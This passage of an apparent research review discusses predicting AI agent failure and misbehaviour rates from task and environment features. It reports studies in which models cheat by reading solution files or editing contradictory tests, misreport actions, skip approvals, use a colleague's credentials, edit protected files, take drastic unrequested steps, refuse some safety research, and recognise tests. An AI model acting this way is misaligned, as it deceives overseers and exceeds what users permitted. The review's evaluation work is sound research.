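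These entropies also come from a smaller model, Qwen3-8B-Base, scoring Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning about the task rather than the task's own text. They may partly reflect how Claude writes about tasks that are hard for it, so the result is weak evidence of whether the entropy of a bug report would work as well.

The full set adds entropies from four more models, disagreements between the models, the embedding, structural properties of the description, and information about the benchmark. Measuring entropy with more models improved predictions on held-out tasks but not consistently on held-out benchmarks. Krsteski and Meyer suspect the gains were inconsistent because the models share a sensitivity to each benchmark's wording and format.

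### Flexible predictors lose more on new benchmarks

Krsteski and Meyer also compared four ways of combining all 217 numbers. The figures for ridge regression are somewhat higher than in the previous table. This comparison split the tasks into 10 parts instead of 50, but that can't explain the difference on held-out benchmarks. The parentheses give standard deviations across the 17 benchmarks.

| Method | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
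|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.451 | 0.295 (0.230) |
| Ridge regression | 0.454 | 0.277 (0.259) |
| XGBoost (many decision trees) | 0.453 | 0.190 (0.199) |
| Random forest | 0.475 | 0.130 (0.250) |

The random forest was the best method on held-out tasks and the worst on held-out benchmarks. It ordered 68.3% of task pairs correctly on familiar benchmarks and 54.5% on new ones, compared with 50% for guessing. A forest can learn a separate rule for each benchmark, for example that long descriptions mean hard tasks in one and easy tasks in another. Such rules are useless on a benchmark it has never seen. Linear regression has to use the same weights for every benchmark, which is probably why it did better than the forest on new ones.

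The same thing happened when *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) predicted whether training a language model further on a given dataset would make it misbehave more often. On new datasets but familiar models, flexible methods (tree-based methods and neural networks) reached an AUROC of up to 0.95, against 0.92 for logistic regression. On new datasets and models stronger than any in the fitting data, logistic regression scored 0.79 and the flexible methods scored 0.74 to 0.77. Choosing the method with the best score on familiar models would therefore have given worse predictions for the stronger models.

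Predictions for held-out benchmarks are also less reliable than the averages suggest. For ridge regression, the standard deviation across benchmarks is almost as large as the average, so a benchmark one standard deviation below average has a rank correlation of about 0.02. With 17 benchmarks and that much spread, an average has a standard error of about 0.06. If the other feature sets vary as much, the 0.04 gap between entropy and length on held-out benchmarks may be due to chance.

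Human completion time predicts difficulty much better than length does in the same data. Krsteski and Meyer tested how well fitted difficulty predicts the logarithm of the median human time on the 1,676 tasks that have one. With linear regression, the rank correlation on held-out benchmarks averaged 0.464, compared with 0.225 to 0.295 for linear methods predicting difficulty from 217 features. A rank correlation is the same in both directions, so ordering these tasks by human time would recover their difficulty equally well. The comparison isn't fair, because only some of the tasks have human times and those tasks may vary more in length. It is still the most direct evidence so far that one well-chosen number can predict difficulty better than many features on an unfamiliar benchmark.

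Krsteski and Meyer also suggest using the prediction errors to find faulty tasks. Their two examples, both discussed in an OpenAI audit, come from SWE-bench Verified. One leaves out information that the agent needs, and agents solved it 9% of the time. Models had probably seen the other in training, and agents solved it 72% of the time. The predictor gave both the same standardised difficulty, 0.05, so the first was harder than predicted by 1.41 standard deviations and the second easier by 0.56. Both errors are in the expected direction, but errors of this size are common when a predictor is this weak. With a correlation of 0.4 and a roughly normal distribution, about a quarter of all tasks would be easier than predicted by at least 0.56 standard deviations, so the second example would hardly stand out in an audit.

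### Hard issues, weak models and bad runs

AUROC can also mislead when a predictor uses the first steps of an agent's run so that someone can stop a failing run early. Although such predictors don't describe the task itself, a high AUROC may still reflect only how hard the task is.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two tasks from the Django web framework. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving the first nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the first task and 0.9 to every attempt at the second. Pairing each of the 10 failures with each of the 10 successes gives 100 pairs. The predictor ranks 81 correctly, ties on the 18 pairs from the same task, and gets one wrong. Counting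 each tie as half, its AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5.

With more tasks, pairs from the same task become very rare. If w is their share of all pairs, then

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between tasks).

In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) calculated w for seven recent models that each attempted the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified once. They used the 2,840 runs that were still going after 20 steps. Of the 494,109 pairs of a failed and a successful run, 99.66% came from different issues. A predictor that improved from guessing to perfect ranking within every issue would therefore gain only 0.0017 in pooled AUROC.

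Shi and Assunção compared their predictors with scores that use no information from the run. The difficulty score is the share of 16 other models that failed the issue. The model score is how often the model failed on other issues.

| Score | AUROC, all pairs | AUROC, pairs from the same issue |
|---|---|---|
| Issue difficulty | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Model identity | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.93 | 0.72 |
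| Predictors that read the run | 0.62–0.63 | 0.60–0.61 |

Among runs on the same issue, the model's identity predicts failure better than the predictors that read the first 20 steps. The predictors seem to work partly by detecting which model is running. Their AUROC was 0.68 to 0.69 when the generally weaker model failed and the stronger one succeeded, but 0.42, worse than chance, in the reverse case. Adding a predictor's output to issue difficulty and model identity had no measurable effect in any of 18 versions.

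These results are encouraging for deciding beforehand which issues to give a model, but discouraging for stopping failing runs. A single difficulty number, which requires results from 16 other models, has an AUROC of 0.92, and model identity adds only 0.005. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the same difference in data with repeated runs. With a fixed token budget, using difficulty to allocate computation worked better than stopping runs early. Early stopping would be worthwhile only if predictors reached a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93, but predictors early in a run reached 0.50 to 0.55.

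### How much one difficulty per issue leaves out

Shi and Assunção also used repeated runs of two Llama models on 522 issues to estimate how much variation in outcomes a single difficulty per issue misses because models have different strengths. Issue difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation, and differences between runs of the same model on the same issue accounted for 42%. Only 4.6% came from one model doing better on particular issues than expected from its overall ability. By matching issues to models, a description with many features could explain that 4.6% beyond what a perfectly estimated difficulty explains. The share could be larger for models from different developers, because these two are fairly old and come from the same family.

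Ordinary leaderboards make this share easy to overestimate. The best of the seven recent models solved 76.8% of the issues, while 86.8% were solved by at least one of them. Luck can produce a gap this large even if the models don't have different strengths. If model A solves each issue with probability 0.7 and model B independently solves it with probability 0.6, at least one of them succeeds 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 88% of the time. Running A twice would do better, at 91%. Shi and Assunção simulated models that all find the same issues hard, and the simulated gaps were about as large as the real one. They haven't yet measured how much specialisation this test could detect, so the result doesn't rule out different strengths.

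### Difficulty that comes from the source of the task

A descriptor may also predict failure simply because it reveals where a task came from. In *Timeline-Bench*, Gupta, Arora and Tankala (2026) tested 16 agents on 56 video-editing tasks, each requiring a finished video, such as a commercial cut from raw footage. Professional editors compared the agents' videos with a human-made reference edit without knowing which was which, and the researchers fitted a Rasch formula to the editors' votes.

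The tasks come from four collections, and the collection alone explained 51% of the variation in difficulty. Agents won or tied in 28.7% of comparisons on Cinestudy, a set of public editing exercises, and in 6.8% on a commissioned set of short portrait videos. Within collections, none of 20 descriptors predicted difficulty. The descriptors included the requested video length, the amount of source footage and the editing skills required. The largest correlation was 0.24, which was not significant after correcting for the number of descriptors tested.

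Without the comparison within collections, some of these descriptors would probably have looked useful. Every task in the hardest collection requires captions, colour matching and reframing for a portrait screen, and almost no other task does. Someone who pooled all 56 tasks could conclude that portrait videos are hard for agents, when the collection might be hard for another reason, such as the quality of its reference edits. An agency supplied the references for the commissioned tasks, while those for Cinestudy came from videos that people had linked in public comments. Agents would win less often against better references even if the tasks were no harder.

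The test within collections is too small to show that the descriptors are useless. With 56 tasks and 20 descriptors, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant after the correction. This test would have missed the weak relationships that Krsteski and Meyer found with over 5,000 tasks.

### Relationships that reverse within groups

Pooling benchmarks can even reverse the relationship between a descriptor and the failure rate. Suppose that in one benchmark, tasks with 100-word descriptions fail 30% of the time and tasks with 200-word descriptions fail 20% of the time. In a harder benchmark, 800-word tasks fail 80% of the time and 900-word tasks fail 70%. Longer descriptions go with fewer failures within each benchmark, perhaps because the extra words explain what to do, but with more failures when the two are pooled. An evaluator who learned the pooled relationship and applied it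 to a single benchmark would rank the tasks backwards.

Chen and colleagues found a real example when forecasting misbehaviour after training. One of their four inputs is how often a model picks the misbehaving answer to multiple-choice questions before training. Across all 16 kinds of misbehaviour, including flattery, deception and needless refusal, a higher starting rate seemed to mean a higher risk that training would make the misbehaviour worse. But within a single kind, the models that got worse had slightly lower starting rates.

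The pooled relationship arises because the kinds of misbehaviour that training easily increases are also more common before training. Chen and colleagues consider the reversed relationship largely an artefact too. They count a model as worse only if its rate rises clearly above its starting rate, and a higher starting rate makes the measured rise smaller. The starting rate has a small negative weight in the fitted formula, but this is no longer significant (p = 0.09) once the analysis allows for similarities between results from the same dataset. The starting rate alone had an AUROC of 0.410 on the held-out models and datasets, so neither relationship is a sound basis for judging a new model.

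The length of an agent's run is also an inconsistent predictor of failure. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an analysis of 9,374 runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção, in which an agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones. But among different agents attempting the same task, failed runs were often shorter. This may be because a strong agent keeps working on a problem that a weak one gives up on, though that is a guess.

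### A fair test of one number against many

The comparison of text length with 217 features passes more of these checks than most studies, but length is a weak choice of number. A better test would follow these steps:

- Choose the single number before seeing the test results, and choose a strong candidate, such as human completion time.
- Use the same fitting methods for the number and for the full description, and include a simple linear one.
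- Use only information that is available before the attempt.
- Hold out whole groups, such as repositories and benchmarks, and choose the method without looking at them.
- Compare both predictors with rules that ignore the individual task: the agent's average, the benchmark's average and, where possible, the model's identity.
- Measure ranking separately for each agent and benchmark, and check that the descriptor points in the same direction in each. Report calibration as well if anyone will use the probabilities.
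- Report every benchmark, including those where the number fails. METR's main cross-domain analysis left out benchmarks on which human time predicted failure weakly, which makes human time look more dependable than it is.
- Work out beforehand how small a difference the test could detect. With a few dozen tasks, a finding of no difference means very little.

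## Predicting misbehaviour rates from features of the evaluation environment

An evaluator may also want to know how often an agent will cheat on the 500 programming tasks, deceive the user or carry out a harmful request. For these predictions, the descriptor applies to the whole scenario, including the task, the instructions, the tools and any simulated people. The single number could measure the difficulty of the task, the pressure on the model or how realistic the scenario looks.

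### Why misbehaviour is harder to predict than wrong answers

Misbehaviour is often rare. If a model behaves well in all of 100 runs, its rate of misbehaviour could still be 3%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of 100 clean runs (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). An evaluator needs about 2,300 runs of each of two scenarios to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a rate of 1% in one and 2% in the other.

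Evaluators also usually rely on a judge model to decide whether a conversation contains deception or sabotage. Suppose 1% of conversations contain misbehaviour, and the judge catches all of it but also flags 2% of the innocent conversations. Out of 10,000 conversations, it flags 100 correctly and 198 wrongly, so about two thirds of its flags are false. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. Their judge flagged a small share of runs. They checked some of these by hand and found only false alarms, and a descriptor fitted to such flags would predict the judge's mistakes rather than the models' misbehaviour.

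Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with reasoning. A low misbehaviour rate in such a test is weak evidence of a low rate in real use.

### Difficulty: harder games and more cheating

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted opportunities to cheat so that they could detect cheating without a judge. Models played text games with access to a simulated file system, which held a file with the solution and the game's source code, which contained a bug. The bug in Wordle, for example, filled in any guess shorter than five letters with letters from the secret word. A program recorded whether the model opened the file or exploited the bug.

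Each of three games had five difficulty levels. Wordle allowed six guesses at the easiest level and two at the hardest, the Tower of Hanoi had three to seven disks, and a sliding-tile puzzle started 5 to 50 random moves from its solution. Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6 Plus and GPT-5 Codex played the games. For most models and games, the share of runs in which the model cheated rose steadily with difficulty.

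The difficulty probably caused the increase, because it was the only thing the researchers changed. The hardest version of Wordle is the shortest, which counts against the alternative explanation that longer games give a model more time to look around. The size of the effect is less certain, because each combination of model, game and level had ten runs, so the standard error of each rate is up to 16 percentage points.

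Misbehaviour rates also depend on how hard it is to cheat. In another Wordle test, Roth and colleagues hid the solution file deeper and deeper among other files, and finally encrypted it. Cheating became less common at each step. Qwen and Kimi opened the file in every run when the prompt told them where it was, and never at any other level. A predictor that used only the difficulty of the game would give the same risk at every level.

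Which models cheat most also depends on the kind of cheating available. The researchers ran 12 models on a larger set of games. GLM-5.1 opened solution files in 10% of runs and read its opponent's secret instructions in 60%, while the rates for Grok 4.1 Fast were 56.3% and 25.7%, respectively. Across the 12 models, the rates of opening solution files and exploiting bugs have a rank correlation of only about 0.1. This estimate is imprecise with so few models, but it fits the results from the safety benchmarks on which one ability value per model was not enough.

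Opening a file isn't always cheating. The standard Wordle prompt told models about the file system and did not forbid reading other files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open one out of curiosity. When they forbade hacks, cheating became less common but did not stop. In a series of ten games, a model that had cheated once nearly always cheated again, which suggests intent. This repetition also means that ten games in one series give much less information than ten separate games.

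### Pressure: what models say and what they do

The same experiment varied how much pressure the prompt put on the model to win. The mildest prompts gave winning as the goal, stronger ones included promises of reward and threats of punishment, and the strongest included a threat to replace the model with another if it lost. Cheating differed little between prompts, and Claude and Gemini cheated less under more pressure.

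Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, used hypotheses from criminology to test how pressure affects AI models. One source was general strain theory, which holds that blocked goals and harsh treatment make crime more likely. They questioned seven models in 2,310 conversations, then had five of them work as coding agents.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Pressure makes models prefer smaller, earlier rewards | Supported: the rate at which delayed rewards lost value rose 2.8-fold |
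| The same pressure sentence does more as a follow-up than in a new conversation | Supported: that rate was 4.5 times higher after a follow-up |
| More pressure makes models more willing to say they would take a shortcut | Supported among models told to assume human impulses: the odds rose 40% per level |
| Assuming human impulses makes models more willing to say so | Supported: 64 of 700 answers, against 1 of 700 |
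| Answers that choose a shortcut contain more excuses | Supported: 3.23 kinds of excuse per answer, against 0.02 |
| Agents cheat more under pressure | Not supported after correcting for several tests |
| Agents cheat less when told that a human reviews every change | Not supported after the same correction |
| Stated willingness is only weakly related to cheating | Supported |

The questions about shortcuts had five levels of pressure: none, a deadline, an impossible task, repeated failure with criticism, and a threat of shutdown. When instructed to assume human impulses, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the shortcut in 25% of dilemmas at the lowest level and 65% at the highest. Most of the effect came from DeepSeek and Qwen3.7-Plus. Four of the seven models never chose a shortcut.

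In the agent experiment, each of 20 small Python tasks came with a written specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so an honest solution had to fail it. Ozer and Nti counted an attempt as cheating if the agent edited the tests or changed its program to pass the contradictory test. They could check both without a judge. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen in 69% and DeepSeek in 65%.

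Pressure raised the odds of cheating by an estimated 76%, with a 95% interval from 1% to 207%. An unplanned analysis suggests why the estimate was so uncertain. The three models that cheated did so in 68% of attempts without pressure, 86% after repeated failure and 67% under a threat of shutdown. A straight line fitted to these rates, with the levels numbered 0, 1 and 2, would have almost no slope. The kind of pressure may therefore matter more than how severe it sounds.

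Pressure adds little to a prediction, even with a separate rate for each level. For the three models that cheated, predicting their overall rate gives a Brier score of 0.196, and using the rate for each pressure level lowers it only to 0.188. Across all five models, replacing the overall rate with each model's own rate lowers the score from 0.246 to 0.112. These scores are slightly optimistic because the rates come from the same attempts.

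A change in the instructions had a much larger effect. Ozer and Nti added a sentence telling the agent to follow the specification over a contradictory test and to report the conflict. None of seven models then cheated in 280 attempts, although five of them had cheated in 88% of the matching attempts without the sentence. The original instructions were ambiguous because they told the agent to follow the specification but also said the task would be accepted when all tests passed. This ambiguity doesn't fully excuse the agents, whose reasoning recognised the conflict in 97% of the cheating attempts, while only 30% of the final reports explained it clearly.

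Models' stated willingness to take shortcuts was a poor predictor of whether they cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the shortcut in none of its 200 dilemmas but then cheated in 86% of its coding attempts. Across 15 combinations of model and pressure level, willingness and cheating had a rank correlation of 0.30 (p = 0.27), which fell to 0.08 when two more models were included. Both correlations are imprecise because they rest on so few models, and the questions concerned different tasks from the coding test. Even so, an evaluator can't replace the coding test with a questionnaire.

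### Rewording the same scenario

Wording can affect results even when it adds no pressure. A small five-day project in 2026 tested this on three alignment evaluations covering honesty, attempts to persuade, and flattery. The team had GPT-4o-mini write 26 variations of seven prompts, from typing errors to changes of tone, and tested 14 models on them. Larger changes to the wording did not consistently cause more misbehaviour, and more capable models were not consistently more stable.

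In the flattery evaluation, rewording a prompt changed the scores more than rerunning the same prompt did. The pattern was less clear in the other two evaluations. Presenting a request as hypothetical increased flattery, mainly in weaker models, though a few Llama models account for much of that relationship. The project used seven prompts and four runs of each variation, so it could easily have missed real effects. The results are still a reason to average over several wordings before assigning a misbehaviour rate to a scenario, as Roth and colleagues did with three versions of each kind of prompt.

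### How researchers score realism

Many alignment tests use Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model plays the user and simulates the results of the target model's actions. A judge model then scores the transcript. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured how realistic these audits look by pairing each transcript with transcripts of real use. A separate copy of the target model picks the more realistic transcript in each pair, and the *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit. A rate of 50% means it can't tell audits from real use.

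This number depends on more than the scenario. In one experiment, the win rate of ordinary Petri audits was 66% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3% for Claude Opus 4.7, although both sets of audits started from the same scenario descriptions. Computing the number also requires a finished transcript, so the evaluator must run the audit first. People could rate a scenario's realism in advance, but their ratings might not match what a model notices.

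### What happened when realism rose

To make audits more realistic, Ahlqvist and colleagues had a copy of the target model criticise each message from the auditor before it was sent. The auditor then revised the message, and the copy chose the more realistic of the two versions. The table compares ordinary audits with those using this method. The "concerning" score is the judge's overall rating of misbehaviour, from 0 to 1. The first three rows come from an experiment that used a different auditor and judge from the other rows.

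| Target model | Realism win rate | Concerning score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% to 83% | 0.23 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% to 35% | 0.10 to 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% to 11% | 0.14 to 0.16, within noise |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% to 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% to 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% to 23% | Rose slightly |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% to 6% | Fell |

Greater realism was associated with more misbehaviour in most of these models but less in GPT-5.5, so no single rule can predict every model's misbehaviour rate from realism. The measured rate also depends heavily on the set-up. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.10 in ordinary audits in the first experiment and 0.23 on a subset of about 50 scenarios with the other auditor and two judges.

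The kinds of misbehaviour also changed in realistic audits. Sonnet 4.6 refused when an ordinary audit made the harm obvious, but complied when a realistic audit placed the harm inside routine work. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 more often gave in to a sympathetic user who disagreed with them. Opus 4.8 also reported actions it hadn't taken and skipped required approvals during long tasks. GPT-5.5's high scores in ordinary audits had come largely from drastic steps nobody asked for, such as emailing a regulator. The realistic audits rarely created the situations that had prompted these steps, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the organisation instead.

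These changes do not isolate the effect of realism, because the revised audits were also longer and more gradual, and they made the harm less obvious. Each difference could change a model's behaviour even if the model never considered whether it was being tested. Some revised audits also drifted from the behaviour they were supposed to test, especially with GPT-5.5, although its score still fell in the audits that stayed on topic. Ahlqvist and colleagues did not check the concerning scores against human ratings.

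Running the target model inside software that programmers use, such as Claude Code, also made coding audits look more realistic for all five models tested. Scores for concerning behaviour rose from 0.31 to 0.41 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and slightly for two other models, but fell slightly for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The researchers also cite work by Lindner and colleagues, in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave brought sabotage by Gemini agents close to zero.

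The UK AI Security Institute's case study separates two ways a model can recognise a test. The environment can look artificial, for instance because a tool returns implausible results, or the task itself can be suspicious. Souly and colleagues rebuilt the prompts and tools of Claude Code and gave models ordinary coding tasks taken from real use. The best model could tell these simulations from real sessions with only 62% accuracy. But models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios, often because the tasks were unusually sensitive, a clue that a better simulation can't remove.

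The researchers found no sabotage in any of the four models, so their study can't show how realism affects sabotage. Refusals varied, depending mainly on the purpose of the research. Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused to help make models less inclined to preserve themselves or report wrongdoing, but they refused less often when the work was something like improving mathematics. Removing the threat that the research would change or replace the target model made no overall difference.

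### Similar realism, very different misbehaviour

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut real coding sessions partway through and let an auditor continue them. They looked for actions that go beyond what the user asked for. Each of three scenarios started from the same 100 sessions and involved three models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra. A judge model compared a subset of the continued sessions and their originals with other real sessions. The continued sessions had an average win rate of 0.42, and the originals 0.43.

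| Scenario | Change in win rate from the original session | Misbehaviour rate across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague's login details are available when the agent's own fail | −0.005 | 1% to 6% |
| The user only asks questions, and the agent may edit files anyway | −0.023 | 6% to 31% |
| The agent needs to change a write-protected file | −0.009 | 87% to 94% |

Realism was almost the same in all three scenarios, while misbehaviour ranged from 1% to 94%, so realism can't explain the differences. It might still matter in a comparison with less realistic tests.

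An explicit rule had a large effect, as it did in the coding tests with contradictory instructions. When the project instructions said not to edit protected files or change their permissions, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped doing so, and Kimi's rate fell to 13%. Without that rule, an agent could have thought the write protection was a mistake.

The rates also depend on what counts as misbehaviour, just as METR's time horizons depend on how it scores cheating. Lim and Neo had a person check ten sessions for each judge. In two scenarios, the person and the judge agreed on every session they could decide, but in the scenario with questions they agreed on only seven of ten. They disagreed about edits to comments and documentation, which the judge's rules counted as misbehaviour and the person did not. Under the person's stricter definition, about 55% of that judge's flags would be correct,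 so the rate would be roughly half as high.

### Forecasting the worst case from sampled answers

A model that answers billions of queries may produce harmful responses that a test with a few thousand queries never triggers. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small test to a larger number of queries. It estimates the probability that the model gives a harmful response to each test query, in some cases by sampling many responses and counting the harmful ones. It then uses only the riskiest queries to fit how the highest probability in a set of queries rises with the size of the set.

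They found that the logarithm of this highest probability follows a power law. If p(n) is the highest probability among n queries, this can be written as

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−b)

where C and b are fitted numbers. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces a harmful response 0.01% of the time and the riskiest of 1,000 does so 1% of the time. The value of −ln p(n) has then halved, from 9.2 to 4.6. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 10%, and the riskiest of 100,000 a probability of 32%.

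For requests for dangerous information, the researchers extrapolated from sets as small as 900 queries to as many as 90,000. They report that 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is useful for a rare danger but still imprecise, because with a forecast of 1%, the true risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10% within this margin. In multiple-choice tests of behaviour such as power-seeking, the average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods.

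Such an extrapolation works only if the power law continues beyond the tested range and the later queries resemble the tested ones. The second condition could fail if users search for weaknesses or start using the model in a new kind of environment. The method also needs sampled outputs or another estimate of each query's risk, so it can't predict failures from a description of the environment alone. It forecasts how bad the worst query will be without identifying that query.

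### Finding prompts that fail only occasionally

To find individual risky prompts, an evaluator has to decide which ones to run many times. A prompt with a 2% failure rate has a 90% chance of producing no failure in 5 runs, but only a 5% chance in 150. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) compared 5 runs per prompt with 150 on 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, the share of unsafe responses barely changed (7.50% to 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled from 771 to 1,554.

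They then tried to predict which prompts would fail in the 150 runs after passing all of the first five runs. For Qwen, 4,923 prompts passed the first five, and 790 of those (16.0%) failed in the 150. Each prediction came from a predictor fitted to the results of the first five runs on other prompts, none with the same underlying intent. The table gives the failure rate among the tenth of the prompts with the highest predicted risk, divided by the rate among all of them. Random selection would give a value of 1.

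| Ranking method | Numbers per prompt | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | One | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Average similarity to the 5 most similar failed prompts | One | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Share of the 20 most similar prompts that failed | One | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Logistic regression on embedding and text features | Many | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Decision trees on embedding and text features | Many | 2.54 | 1.87 |
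| Decision trees on all features | Many | 2.50 | 2.06 |

A single number that measures similarity to prompts with known failures did nearly as well as the long description, and it beat logistic regression with many features. For Qwen, the best predictor's 95% interval runs from 2.30 to 2.81, which includes the values for both similarity scores. These scores contain much more information than prompt length because they use the model's past failures, so a comparison with length alone would make the long description look essential.

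Some of the hidden failures could be errors by the judge. It agreed with a human rater on 80% of 200 responses, and the rater rejected about a fifth of its failure labels. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe responses, a prompt that never causes a failure still has a 53% chance of being flagged at least once in 150 runs. Predictors may then partly learn which prompts lead to responses the judge mislabels.

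### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares how well one property of an environment and a fuller description predict misbehaviour in environments left out of the fitting data. Broadwater and Broadwater come closest, but they rank individual prompts within one benchmark, so their test doesn't cover tools, simulated people or a new source of scenarios. Chen and colleagues forecast misbehaviour after training, including for new datasets and models, but their inputs don't describe an environment.

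The games with planted opportunities to cheat would suit such a test, because a program records the cheating. A researcher could fit one predictor using difficulty alone and another using difficulty, how well the solution is hidden, the kind of cheating available and whether the instructions forbid it, then test both on games not used for fitting. A number of disks can't be compared directly with a number of guesses, so difficulty would need a measure that works for every game, such as how often models fail when the file system contains nothing to exploit.
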